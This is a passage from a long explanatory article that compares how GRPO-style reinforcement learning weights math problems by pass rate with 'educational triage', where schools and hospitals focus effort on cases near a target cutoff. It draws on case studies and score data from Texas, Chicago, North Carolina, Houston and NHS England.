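so GRPO with large groups raises the average of this quantity over all problems, while Dr. GRPO raises the average pass rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, both derived the result. Raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% adds 0.083 to GRPO's objective, and raising one from 50% to 51% adds 0.020. Statisticians have long used the same transformation on proportions, because it makes the sampling error about equally large whatever the true proportion is.

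Both objectives are highest when the model solves every problem every time. Davis and Recht infer that a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same result under either, and that the choice affects only the path training takes. They see no reason to prefer any transformation to the plain pass rate, but they say the practical effect of a transformation is hard to guess when there are many problems. The path matters if the model cannot solve every problem or if training stops before it does, as real training runs do.

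Heckel and colleagues find that, in an idealised model of a single problem, GRPO's weights raise the pass rate to a target in the fewest updates possible for a fixed total amount of weight. If the compute used for rollouts also counts, the best weights shift toward hard problems, where a correct rollout takes many attempts to find.

### How often a group is silent

The large-group figures for GRPO overstate how much the model learns from hard and easy problems, because they ignore how often a small group is silent. If rollouts are independent, the chance that all *G* are right is *p*ᴳ and the chance that all are wrong is (1−*p*)ᴳ, so

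$$\Pr(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

A group gives no training signal when its answers are all right or all wrong. With eight rollouts, this happens about 92% of the time at a pass rate of 0.01, 66% at 0.05, 43% at 0.1 and less than 1% at 0.5. The formula is symmetric, so a problem the model solves 90% of the time also gives no signal 43% of the time. At a pass rate of 0.01, the model needs 13 groups on average, or about 100 rollouts, to produce one with both a right and a wrong answer.

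Small groups therefore bring GRPO closer to Dr. GRPO. If groups whose rollouts all pass or all fail are counted as zeros, GRPO's average multiplier at a pass rate of 0.05 is 44% of its value at 0.5 with very large groups, but only 25% with groups of eight. For Dr. GRPO it is 19% at any group size. Bay and Yearick calculate that GRPO's average multiplier comes within 5% of its large-group value with 11 rollouts for a problem with a pass rate of 0.5, and with 69 for one with a pass rate of 0.05. A uniform group size of 8 or 16, which is common, gives the hardest problems far too few rollouts to get that close.

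Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 competition and textbook problems. The dataset records how many times Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answered each problem correctly in 64 attempts. At a group size of 8, 44% of the problems would produce a silent group, and at 64, 17% still would. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so the formula's assumption of independent rollouts has little effect on the estimate.

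Over 64 attempts at each problem, the model never solved 4.0% of the problems and solved 7.2% every time. Bay and Yearick treat this combined 11.2% as producing no update at any group size, which is too strict because a problem with a true pass rate of 1% has a better than even chance of failing 64 times in a row. The model would eventually solve some of the problems it never solved here, but the extra attempts would take more compute.

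In Big-Math, GRPO's division would shift more of the update toward the easiest and hardest problems. With very large groups, problems with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 would account for 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. Problems with pass rates between 0.4 and 0.6 would account for 17.5% under GRPO and 22.8% under Dr. GRPO. These totals add up the multipliers and ignore differences in the length of the directions.

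These figures describe one fixed model. In training, the silent share depends on how well the problems suit the model. Sha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on 250 problems in groups of eight. When they picked problems at random, 38% of the groups in the first ten steps were silent. With DAPO's filter, a 60-step run generated 8,256 rollouts and used 3,840. Of the unused rollouts, 3,325 belonged to silent groups and the others to mixed groups left over once the batch was full.

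Hernandez and colleagues measured how GRPO's updates were divided among problems in two training runs. On grade-school word problems, 36% of the total came from problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. On number puzzles, that group accounted for under 10%, and 40% came from problems with pass rates between 0.5 and 0.7. These shares depend on how many problems fall into each range as well as how much each problem contributes. Easy problems can therefore dominate the updates if they make up most of the training set, even though each has little effect.

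### A simulated run on 6,000 problems

Bay and Yearick also simulated training under all three rules. They used 6,000 artificial problems, each with its own skill number and a pass rate given by the logistic curve, with starting values drawn from Big-Math. At each of 150 steps, every problem got a new group of eight right-or-wrong results, and the rule then adjusted its skill number.

The share of silent groups matched the formula almost exactly and rose toward 100% as the model became certain to solve more of the problems. Problems with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 accounted for 17.0% of the total update under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO, a much smaller gap than in the large-group calculation. But the difference added up over the run, and the average pass rate on the quarter of problems that started out hardest reached 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. DAPO was the fastest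 of the three but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

The close match to the formula mostly confirms the arithmetic, because the simulation draws its results from the distribution the formula assumes. GRPO's multiplier is at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's for every mixed group, so if both rules used the same learning rate, some of GRPO's advantage over Dr. GRPO on hard problems came from taking bigger steps everywhere. The simulation also used no language model. It gave each problem its own skill number, so progress on one problem couldn't affect another.

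### Where the comparison with a school breaks down

The school in the economic model planned ahead, so it gave the most help to the weakest pupil worth helping and none to a pupil just below. A training update depends only on the slope at the model's current position, not on whether a long series of improvements would be worthwhile, so the sharp drop in effort disappears. A problem with a pass rate of 0.05 has a small effect whenever its group contains both right and wrong answers, and one at 0.04 has a slightly smaller effect slightly less often.

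GRPO computes the weights from the results of the answers it samples, so no one has to identify the borderline problems in advance. Teachers, by contrast, may misjudge which students are close to the pass mark, as Rahman suggested for the Advanced Placement bonus. People still affect the outcome by choosing which problems to include and how many rollouts to sample, but triage can occur without anyone intending it.

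A bigger difference is that all problems share one set of parameters, so an update from one problem changes the model's answers to all of them, while tutoring one pupil does not directly teach another. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training on one or two maths problems worked as well as training on thousands, and the starting model could already almost solve one of the most effective examples. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) trained three models on grade-school word problems and tested them on eight other maths benchmarks. Most scores rose, with larger gains on benchmarks that resembled the training problems, although one model's score fell from 17.0% to 16.0% in one comparison.

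Shared parameters can also do harm. According to *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026), an update that helps one problem will hurt another if their pass rates rise in opposing directions in parameter space. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), training on a single problem raised the model's score on it from 11 to 16 correct out of 16, but lowered its score on a related family of problems from 64 to 23 out of 64. This set-up is extreme, and a batch of several hundred problems would normally include some that push the parameters the other way. But *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found a similar effect in ordinary RLVR runs, where learning to solve some problems made the model less likely to produce correct solutions to others.

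How much training on one difficulty level helps with others seems to depend on the task. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, compared the update that would help one level most with the update from another. Training on the hardest puzzles also helped substantially with easier ones in Sudoku, but much less in programming and artificial maths problems. Their main experiments trained models on worked examples instead of right-or-wrong rewards, so the pattern may differ under RLVR. Either way, the size of a problem's own update is a poor guide to how much its pass rate will rise, because training on other problems can raise the pass rate even when the problem itself never produces an update.

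The set of borderline problems also changes during training, since the model can go from almost never solving a problem to almost always solving it within one run. GRPO's weights adjust automatically because each step uses new rollouts. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of weighting as an implicit curriculum, in which newly solvable problems gain influence and mastered ones lose it.

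Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, studied when such a progression reaches the hard problems. They proved results for a very simple model and also ran training experiments on multiplication problems with numbers of different lengths. When the lengths rose in small steps, the model learned the short problems first, and that made slightly longer ones solvable often enough to learn from. When the training set had large gaps between lengths, the long problems gave little or no training signal for long stretches. Some pass rates then jumped, and others did not improve.

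## Case studies: how staff sort pupils and patients

School and hospital staff have to decide which pupils or patients are borderline, whereas GRPO picks out borderline problems automatically. A few researchers have watched staff make these decisions and asked about their reasons.

### The D-to-C conversion in two London schools

*Rationing Education* (2000), by Gillborn and Youdell, draws on interviews and observations in two London secondary schools. Pupils in England take GCSE exams in each subject at about 16, and the league tables of the time ranked schools by the percentage of pupils with at least five GCSEs at grade C or above. This created one cutoff for the grade in each subject and another for the number of subjects. Turning a D into a C therefore raised the school's percentage if the pupil had exactly four other GCSEs at C or above, but not if the pupil had two or nine.

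Thompson (2020), in a summary for sociology students, describes how the schools organised everything around this percentage. Staff concentrated extra help on borderline pupils, left the safe ones to pass on their own, and gave up on those they judged hopeless. Neal and Schanzenbach credit the book with coining the term "educational triage" for this practice.

In the economic model, the school knows each pupil's ability, but the London teachers had to judge it. In an article for the education magazine TES, Gillborn and Youdell wrote that working-class and Black pupils were disproportionately likely to be judged to lack the "ability" or the right "attitude" to succeed. Under triage, such judgements help determine who gets extra instruction. In the earlier example, with a pass mark of 50, the school gives 11 points of extra instruction to a pupil at 45 and none to a pupil at 35. If teachers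 underrate the pupil at 45 by ten points, that pupil gets none either, despite being among those it would most help to pass.

### Bubble pupils in a Texas elementary school

Jennifer Booher-Jennings, then a graduate student at Columbia University, spent months observing an urban elementary school in Texas and interviewing its teachers. Her article *Below the bubble* (2005) explains how the teachers responded to a state rating that depended on how many pupils passed the Texas Assessment of Knowledge and Skills, or TAKS. To pass, pupils generally had to get 65 to 70% of the questions right.

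Benton reports in *TAKS push not so equal*, a newspaper column about the study, that teachers gave pupils a sample test in the autumn and used the results to sort them into "passers", "bubble kids" just below the standard, and "remedial" pupils further below. The bubble pupils got sessions with the reading specialist, tutoring after school and on Saturdays, small-group attention in class, and extra reading time with librarians and even the PE teacher.

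The teachers explained the choice by pupils' distance from the cutoff. One told Booher-Jennings that a pupil who improved from 22 to 40 still would not be close, while a pupil scoring 60 was "in shooting range". Another knew that pupils below 55 were supposed to get remedial help but "definitely" gave more attention to the bubble pupils. Statements like these are the best evidence that triage can be deliberate, because the teachers described their motives themselves.

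Whether a pupil seemed hopeless also depended on the time allowed. A teacher said of a pupil who had scored 25%: "It would take two years to get her to pass the test." The pupil could be helped, but the benefit would have gone to whoever taught her two years later. Almost all the teachers complained that colleagues in earlier grades had sent them unprepared pupils, and Benton suspected that earlier neglect had produced some of the "hopeless" cases. That is plausible, but a study lasting months in one school could not follow neglected pupils through several grades.

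Teachers feared a bad rating, but Booher-Jennings argued that the district and the wider system had also changed how they saw themselves and each other by equating good teaching with high test scores. In a later commentary, *No Child's mandates failing some students*, Booher-Jennings (2006) blamed policymakers for the incentive, since the teachers were doing what the law rewarded. She wanted schools to get credit when a pupil improved without reaching the pass mark.

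Benton reported that bubble pupils usually passed. Some pupils just below the standard in autumn would have passed in spring without the tutoring, so it is unclear how many passed because of it. It is also unclear what the remedial pupils would have learned if the school had divided the specialist's time differently.

### Pupils who do not count toward the rating

The Texas teachers also sorted pupils into "accountables", whose scores would affect the school's rating, and "unaccountables", whose scores would not. Benton explained in *Is TAKS approach fair?* that the unaccountable pupils were mostly those in special education whose scores the state left out and those who had enrolled after the last Friday in October. One teacher required her accountable pupils to attend tutoring three days a week and put the ten others in her class "on the back burner". In a planning meeting, a teacher asked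 whether she needed to worry about a pupil who was not accountable, and a colleague told her not to.

Favouring pupils whose results count toward the school's rating is different from helping borderline pupils, because it does not depend on a pupil's chance of passing. A pupil who arrives in November one point below the pass mark is borderline, but a pass would add nothing to the rating because the state does not count late arrivals. Measuring progress instead of passes would not help that pupil unless the state also counted late arrivals.

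A consultant's advice to teachers combined the two ways of sorting. It told them to colour yellow the pupils who could pass with a little extra help, and red those who had no chance or did not count. The consultant said the yellow pupils would give them "the biggest return on your investment". Booher-Jennings published the advice in 2006, and Education Next's *Accountability Incentives* reproduces it.

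A school can also change which pupils count toward its rating. Booher-Jennings found that teachers referred pupils for special education to remove "liabilities" to the rating. The earlier school of 200 pupils, three passes short of its 60% quota, could reach it by getting five pupils who were certain to fail excluded from the count. It would then have 117 passes out of 195, exactly 60%, though no pupil had learned more. Exclusion works best on the weakest pupils, whom teachers merely ignore when they focus on those near the cutoff.

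Teachers and academics had described similar practices under the state's previous test. The Texas Observer quoted a Rice University professor, a critic of the system, who had heard from teachers that some schools applied for special education status for pupils they knew would not qualify, so that the pupils could skip the test while the applications were pending. The number of special education pupils in Texas grew by 60% between 1994 and 1998. The magazine linked this growth to the test, but wider diagnosis could also have contributed.

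Exclusions on this scale can change ratings. Benton reported an analysis by Booher-Jennings and Andrew Beveridge of every school in the Houston district. If all pupils had taken the test and all scores had counted, 37.7% of the schools would have received a lower rating because of their reading scores, and nearly 28% because of their maths scores. These figures include pupils nobody tried to exclude, such as those whose families moved house in November, so they measure the rule's effect on ratings, not how often schools abused it.

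### Chicago schools on probation

Under Chicago's 1996 reform, the district put 109 elementary schools on probation because fewer than 15% of their pupils scored at or above national norms in reading and maths on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. If a school on probation did not improve enough, the district could replace its principal and teachers. Lower cutoffs on the same test decided whether pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 had to attend summer school and perhaps repeat the year.

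In a chapter of *No Child Left Behind and the Reduction of the Achievement Gap*, White and Rosenbaum studied teachers and administrators at one Chicago school that served poor families. According to Neal and Schanzenbach, the chapter documents deliberate decisions to shift resources from weak pupils to those with a more realistic chance of reaching a cutoff. When the school started an after-school programme, staff aimed it at pupils near the cutoff scores.

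In *High Stakes Accountability in Urban Elementary Schools*, Diamond and Spillane describe a similar programme in more detail. They compared two schools on probation with two high-performing ones. Their data came from a project whose researchers spent 50 to 70 days in each school in 1999-2000, observing meetings and lessons and interviewing staff. At one of the probation schools, which they call Field, tutoring ran three days a week from 2:30 to 4:30, with one class for each grade. The assistant principal told teachers that a colleague had picked the pupils with "the most potential to improve". Other pupils could also attend, but an administrator later explained that the school was targeting those closest to passing.

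At a school where only about 15% of pupils reach the national norm, triage favours those just short of it, who are already ahead of most of their classmates. An outside adviser to Field described schools that "leave behind" the lowest performers and concentrate on higher ones because the district demands that the schools get off probation.

Waxton, the other probation school, also favoured some grades and subjects over others. Its adviser gave exam preparation books only to teachers in the grades that counted. Of the eight staff training meetings the researchers observed, four were mostly or entirely about testing. The principal put reading first, partly because it could affect probation and partly because maths scores were already slightly higher.

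In the two high-performing schools, at least half the pupils met national norms, so the schools were not at risk of probation. Staff there worked on all grades and offered help to pupils at every level. This fits the prediction that triage is strongest where a quota is at stake, but the comparison covers only four schools, which Diamond and Spillane picked from the top and bottom of their sample. They also note that high-performing schools had more capacity to analyse test results.

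At Baxter, one of the high-performing schools, fifth-grade teachers were pleased that more pupils had reached national norms, until they saw that the gains came from pupils moving from the second quarter of the distribution to the third. They concluded that they had probably been aiming lessons at the middle of a mixed class. The school then decided to aim whole-class lessons higher and go over the material again with pupils who needed it. Someone who saw only the scores might have mistaken the original pattern for triage around the national norm, although the teachers had not set out to favour anyone.

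The case studies cannot show how common triage was. Education Next observed that journalists' accounts of it relied almost entirely on anecdote. Benton had talked to dozens of Texas teachers who did some version of it, but did not think all teachers did.

### Emergency departments as the deadline nears

Evidence from hospitals is less direct. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) drew on surveys of doctors, inspections, audits and a parliamentary inquiry rather than on watching or interviewing staff. From 2001 the government published a star rating for every NHS organisation in England, based largely on a few key targets, and managers with poor results were more likely to lose their jobs.

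The share of patients who stayed more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April to June 2004, although more people were coming. The official figures may overstate the hospitals' performance, however. They show that 96% of patients left within four hours in 2004-05, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported doing so.

Bevan and Hood class five responses to emergency targets as gaming, including a cluster of patient departures around the four-hour mark. Doctors surveyed by the British Medical Association also reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while the government was measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. "Gaming" is a harsh word for bringing in more staff, since patients who came in that period probably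 did get faster care. The word fits keeping patients in ambulances better, because this lengthens the real wait to shorten the recorded one, and those ambulances cannot answer other calls.

The fifth response concerned a separate 12-hour cutoff for getting an emergency patient into a hospital bed. Inspectors described staff meeting it by moving trolleys into hallways and counting them as beds. None of the five accounts covers how staff treated patients who had already passed four hours, when a pass-fail reward gives the least reason to hurry, so they don't test the King's Fund's view that staff do not simply give up on these patients.

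The targets for planned operations gave hospitals a reason to treat patients who had already waited too long. They applied to patients still waiting at the end of March, so treating someone who had waited 14 months removed a failure from the count. By March 2003 England reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

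The clearest parallel with triage in schools comes from ambulance services, which had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood report strong allegations that some services moved depots from the countryside to towns. Doing so would let ambulances reach more urban patients within eight minutes but put them farther from rural patients, many of whom they could not have reached in time anyway.

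Bevan and Hood put the share of organisations that gamed their targets at between 7% and 33% in the studies they cite. The lower figure matches an audit that found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at 3 of 41 trusts, and the upper figure matches a finding that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times. Both findings concern altered records, so they don't measure how often staff moved effort from one patient to another. Nobody audited the figures systematically, and much of the evidence emerged by chance.

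However, harm was recorded at one major hospital, which met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Follow-ups did not count toward any target, so these patients, like the late arrivals in Texas, could not affect the rating no matter how much they needed attention. Staff incident forms showed that 25 of them lost their vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher.

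## Comparing pupils before and after a pass mark matters

Case studies describe how teachers sort pupils, but they cannot measure how the sorting affected scores. To estimate that effect, researchers compare similar pupils who took the same exam, some when a pass mattered to the school and some when it did not. Most of this work comes from the United States, where the No Child Left Behind Act quickly raised the stakes of state exams and states kept large files of pupils' scores.

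According to Education Next, the Act covered reading and maths in grades 3 to 8 and at least once in high school. It set quotas for subgroups of pupils as well as for whole schools. Lauen and Gaddis (2012), in *Accountability Pressure, Academic Standards, and Educational Triage*, count nine subgroups, including black, Hispanic, poor and special-needs pupils. If any subgroup missed its target, the whole school failed for that year. A school that missed a target could still pass if its share of proficient pupils had risen enough since earlier years. After two failures in a row, schools that received federal money for poor pupils had to offer transfers or tutoring, and faced a remote possibility of takeover. Other schools suffered only bad publicity.

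A pupil could belong to several subgroups at once, so a single pass might count toward several quotas.

### Chicago's fifth graders in 2001 and 2002

Neal and Schanzenbach could study the law's effect in Chicago because the exam was already in place before its results had serious consequences. Illinois had tested pupils in grades 3, 5 and 8 since 1999, and for three years Chicago's schools took part with the understanding that little depended on the results. In autumn 2001 the state put hundreds of schools on a watch list. President Bush signed the Act in January 2002, and in February Illinois announced that it would retroactively count 2000 as the first year of accountability. Many Chicago schools now expected sanctions unless their results improved that spring.

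The study compares 18,305 pupils who were in fifth grade in 2001 with 19,651 who were in fifth grade in 2002. Both groups had taken the third-grade exam two years earlier, when it still had low stakes.

1. Rank the 2001 pupils by a combination of their third-grade maths and reading scores, and divide them into ten equal groups.
2. Within each tenth, measure how third-grade scores predict fifth-grade scores when little depends on the exam.
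3. Use that relationship to predict a fifth-grade score for each 2002 pupil.
4. Subtract the prediction from the score the pupil actually got.

The table gives the average difference for each tenth, in points on a scale with a standard deviation of 15.

| Tenth, by third-grade scores | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| 3 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| 4 | +1.6 | +1.1 |
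| 5 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| 6 | +2.1 | +1.4 |
| 7 | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| 8 | +1.9 | +1.1 |
| 9 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| 10 (strongest) | +0.8 | 0.0 |

The half-point fall in maths in the weakest tenth is about 0.04 standard deviations, and it was the only statistically significant change in the bottom two tenths. The gains were largest in the sixth tenth, where the maths gain of 0.14 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

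Based on the 2001 results, pupils in the bottom two tenths had less than a 10% chance of reaching either standard. In the fifth tenth, the chance was just over 20% in maths and just under 35% in reading. So the pupils who gained nothing were mostly those who would count as hopeless in the model of a school's effort. The third tenth fits the model less well, because its scores rose even though few of its pupils had much chance of passing. Neal and Schanzenbach suggest that help meant for others may also have benefited these pupils, or that teachers could see promise that wasn't reflected in the earlier scores.

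Luck on the earlier test could easily have biased a comparison like this. Pupils who had a bad day in third grade will usually do better in fifth, so the weakest group's scores tend to rise even without extra help, an effect called regression to the mean. The prediction already accounts for this rise because the 2001 pupils' scores rose in the same way.

Pupils in the middle of the distribution may also have been improving more than others before 2002. Neal and Schanzenbach could not check this because they needed four years of earlier scores and the exam had existed for only three. Instead, they compared the fifth graders of 2004 and 2005, who had all taken both exams under the new law. Scores rose or fell in some tenths of the distribution, but the larger gains in the middle did not reappear. The 2002 pattern barely changed when they compared pupils only within the same schools.

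None of this evidence comes from observing teaching. Whole-class lessons pitched at the middle could produce the same scores as tutoring for borderline pupils. But any other explanation has to account for a change that helped most pupils and missed the weakest fifth. Neal and Schanzenbach estimate that if the same pattern held in every elementary grade the law covered, the law was leaving behind more than 25,000 pupils in Chicago at any one time.

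### A cutoff that weak sixth graders could reach

Chicago's own 1996 reform, which put schools on probation if too few pupils reached national norms, allows a similar comparison. The district used the same form of the Iowa Test of Basic Skills in 1994, 1996 and 1998, so Neal and Schanzenbach could compare pupils from before and after the reform on identical questions. Among fifth graders, pupils in several of the middle tenths gained about 0.1 of a grade in reading, roughly one month of schooling. Pupils at both ends gained nothing or lost a little. The pattern in maths was similar but weaker.

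Sixth graders also faced the separate cutoff for summer school. The district set it far below the national norm, so even pupils in the weakest tenth had almost a 20% chance of reaching it in either subject. The median pupil still had more than a 20% chance of missing it.

Gains were larger in every tenth under the lower cutoff. Pupils in the third and fourth tenths gained more than 0.2 of a grade, or about two months of schooling, in both subjects, and even the weakest tenth showed some sign of improvement. An earlier version of the paper divided pupils into twentieths and found almost no change in the bottom 5%.

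The result fits the idea that a cutoff helps the pupils within reach of it. It doesn't show that teachers were responsible, though, because the threat of summer school gave sixth graders, as well as their school, a pass-fail incentive to work harder.

### Texas, Washington State and England

Other researchers had no scores from before the stakes rose, so they compared pupils who mattered more to their school's rating with pupils who mattered less. Reback did this for Texas in the 1990s, when, according to Education Next, the state already had a system much like the later federal one. Neal and Schanzenbach report that he found larger score gains among pupils whose improvement would add most to the school's pass rate. A pupil's potential effect on the pass rate reflects the incentive more closely than the pupil's rank does, because it depends on the school's position as well as the pupil's.

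Using English data, Burgess and colleagues (2005) found that weaker pupils made less progress in schools where a large share of their classmates were near an important exam threshold. We would expect this if teachers practise triage, because more borderline classmates mean more competition for a teacher's spare time. But schools with many borderline pupils may differ from others in ways unrelated to the threshold.

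Lauen and Gaddis report that Krieg (2008) studied the federal law in Washington State and found larger gains in the middle of the distribution than among low or high achievers. Krieg's later paper, *Which Students are Left Behind?*, used statewide maths scores from third and fourth grade to study the separate quotas for racial groups. In schools likely to face sanctions, pupils from groups that were already doing well gained less over the next year than comparable pupils in passing schools. The gap was larger where sanctions were more likely. A school can therefore shift effort between groups much as it does between individuals, and a pupil far from the cutoff may lose help because their group has already met its quota.

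### North Carolina raises its standards

North Carolina's tests were easy to pass for years. Just before the state raised its standards, 89% of pupils were proficient in maths and 88% in reading. The state raised the maths standard in 2006 and the reading standard in 2008, and in the year after each change the share of proficient pupils fell to 64% in maths and 59% in reading. Many pupils who had been safely above the cutoff were now near or below it.

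Lauen and Gaddis used these changes to test whether a harder standard makes triage worse. Their files held about 1.9 million yearly records for each subject, covering about 500,000 pupils in 1,800 schools. They made three comparisons at once:

- schools that had failed their federal targets the year before against schools that had met them, to measure the effect of pressure;
- years before the standard rose against years after it;
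- pupils near grade level against those at least half a standard deviation below or above it.

After the maths standard rose, the effect of pressure on pupils near grade level increased by 0.22 standard deviations. It increased by about 0.15 for weak pupils and a little over 0.1 for strong ones. In reading, the increases were 0.07 near grade level, 0.05 for weak pupils and roughly zero for strong ones. The difference between the increases for weak pupils and those near grade level was statistically clear in maths but not in reading.

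The weak pupils in pressured schools still gained, but less than their classmates in the middle, so they were "left behind" only in a relative sense. The strong pupils fell further behind the middle than the weak ones did, but this gets less attention because few people worry about strong pupils. The journal version of the study, Lauen and Gaddis (2016), also reports wider gaps between pupils near grade level and those above or below it.

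The comparison uses changes within each school, so permanent differences between schools cannot explain the result. Schools that failed every year, or met their targets every year, contribute nothing to the estimated effect of pressure. These may well include the schools that were almost certain to miss or meet the quota, so the result applies more to schools in between.

### Studies that found little or no triage

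Lauen also co-wrote another study of North Carolina, Ladd and Lauen (2009). It found that pupils below the standard made gains when their school was under pressure, more clearly in maths than in reading, and found little or no evidence that schools ignored pupils far below the standard. But pressure based on pass rates lowered the reading scores of stronger pupils.

Springer (2008) found more favourable results for the federal law. Pupils below the standard gained more than expected in schools under threat of sanctions, and high performers in those schools did no worse as a result. Lauen and Gaddis also list a study by Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz among those that found no triage favouring pupils in the middle.

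Dee and Jacob (2011) compared states that had no accountability system before the federal law with states that already had one, where the law changed less. They used a national test that does not affect any school's rating. They estimated that the law raised fourth-grade maths scores by 0.23 standard deviations and English scores by 0.06, as quoted in *Accountability, test prep incentives, and the design of math and English exams* (Riehl and Welch, 2022). Fourth-grade maths scores improved at both the lower and the top percentiles, which would be unlikely if the law had helped only pupils in the middle.

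In the law's early years, not every grade counted toward a school's rating, so Ballou and Springer (2009) could compare the same kinds of pupils in years when their scores counted and years when they did not. They had scores for more than two million pupils in seven states, from 2002-03 to 2005-06. In their draft, they report a consistent trade-off in the direction that triage predicts. The effect on any one pupil was not large, however, so the study belongs partly with the sceptical ones.

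Evidence from states with tougher requirements also counts against triage. Chalkbeat's *Pressuring schools to raise test scores got diminishing returns* describes a study in which tougher requirements raised national test scores by only about half a point, with no sign of improvement in fourth grade. For comparison, the gap between white and black pupils in eighth-grade maths was 32 points. But the gains were largest among pupils who started at the lowest levels, along with English learners, Hispanic pupils and pupils with disabilities. A simple version of triage predicts the reverse, because a tougher standard should put passing out of reach for more weak pupils.

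### The height of the pass mark

Differences in which pupils were near the cutoff explain much of the disagreement. In a state where 89% of pupils pass, the borderline pupils are the weak ones, so a school that concentrates on them will appear to favor its lowest achievers, while it neglects its strong pupils. Ladd and Lauen found roughly this pattern in reading, and most of the results available to them in 2009 came from before North Carolina raised its standards or soon after.

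Evidence from Houston supports the same point within one school district. *Measure for Measure* (2014), by Jennifer Jennings and Heeju Sohn, analysed scores from 2001 to 2004. According to The Society Pages' summary, *Testing in the Trenches* (2014), more pupils passed the state's reading test than its maths test. In reading, weaker pupils later did better and stronger pupils did worse, while the reverse happened in maths.

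Schools would produce both results if they focused on pupils near the cutoff, because the cutoff was in a different place in each subject. Neither a general tendency to give up on weak pupils nor a general preference for helping them can explain both. Maths and reading differ in other ways, but it isn't obvious why any of those would reverse the pattern.

The North Carolina and Houston results line up with Chicago's when one arranges them by how hard the standard was.

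| Setting | How hard the standard was | Who gained most | Who gained less or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2002 (Neal and Schanzenbach) | About half of US fifth graders would have passed, and fewer in Chicago | Middle | Weakest fifth |
| North Carolina, mostly before the changes (Ladd and Lauen) | Nearly 90% passed | Pupils below the standard | Strong pupils, in reading |
| North Carolina, after the changes (Lauen and Gaddis) | About 60% passed in the first year | Pupils near the standard | Strong pupils, and weak pupils in maths |
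| Houston, reading (The Society Pages) | Easier than maths | Weaker pupils | Stronger pupils |
| Houston, maths (The Society Pages) | Harder than reading | Stronger pupils | Weaker pupils |

Neal and Schanzenbach point out that the Texas standard was also less demanding than the Illinois one. This may be why Lauen and Gaddis list Reback's paper among those that found no triage favouring pupils in the middle, while Neal and Schanzenbach cite it to support their own result. Both descriptions can be right, because the pupils who mattered most to a Texas school's rating could have been well below the middle of the class.

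The state's standard cannot explain everything. The study that Chalkbeat described looked at tougher requirements and still found the largest gains among the lowest-scoring pupils, and Dee and Jacob found fourth-grade gains among both the lowest and highest scorers. Both studies also used a test that schools had no reason to prepare for.

### Real learning or practice for one exam

Houston's pupils also took a test of similar reading and maths skills that did not count toward any rating. Jennings and Sohn found no effect of accountability on inequality in those scores, although gaps had widened and narrowed on the state exam.

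If teachers had given borderline pupils a much better grasp of fractions at other pupils' expense, some of the difference should have shown up on both tests. More likely, schools mainly rationed preparation for one exam's question formats, common topics and timing. Triage would then be less harmful than the state scores suggest, because the neglected pupils mostly missed out on practice for that exam. The borderline pupils' success would also be less impressive.

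Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't matter to them, which makes any difference harder to detect, and finding no effect doesn't show that the effect is zero. Accountability may still have helped some pupils learn, despite the Houston result. Dee and Jacob estimated a fourth-grade maths gain from a test with no stakes for schools, so at least some of the law's average effect was probably learning.

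The Chicago scores all come from the exams that counted. Neal and Schanzenbach say they do not try to determine whether the gains would appear on another test. Their study is therefore good evidence that a pass-fail reward changed whose scores improved on those exams, but much weaker evidence about who learned more.

Riehl and Welch link test practice to the cutoff in a different way. They used technical reports on exams in six states between 2000 and 2008 to estimate how much a small rise in skill would increase a borderline pupil's chance of passing. Maths exams usually had more questions at the right difficulty for these pupils, so the exams measured skill near the cutoff more precisely. Maths exams also often had lower pass rates, which meant more borderline pupils in the average class. In the effort model, this means teachers had a higher marginal return from helping a borderline pupil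 in maths, and more such pupils to help.

By their preferred measure, the incentive to prepare pupils was 22% stronger in maths than in English. Across the studies they reviewed, a 10% increase in the ratio of the maths incentive to the English incentive was associated with an 8% increase in the ratio of the maths effect to the English effect. Among studies of accountability alone, maths effects were on average 75% larger. The stronger incentive in maths helps explain why the reading results in Chicago and North Carolina were weaker than the maths results, though it doesn't rule out the older explanation that children learn more of their reading at home.

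Riehl and Welch assume that teachers aim at borderline pupils, so their result does not independently prove it, though the correlation is roughly what one would expect if the assumption were true. They take no position on whether the practice has any value outside the exam, but they mention research by Chetty and colleagues in which teachers' effects on maths scores varied more than their effects on English scores but were less closely related to pupils' later earnings. Test practice in maths could produce that pattern, but so could other things.

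### Pressure, groupings and lucky scores

There is limited evidence on whether triage is strongest in schools close to their quota. In Chicago, Neal and Schanzenbach grouped schools by how many pupils they could expect to pass. They found no significant gains for the weakest pupils in any group of schools, while average scores rose whether the pressure was modest or great. Jennings and Sohn found suggestive evidence that triage was most pronounced in the lowest-performing schools. Krieg studied racial groups and found stronger effects where sanctions were more likely.

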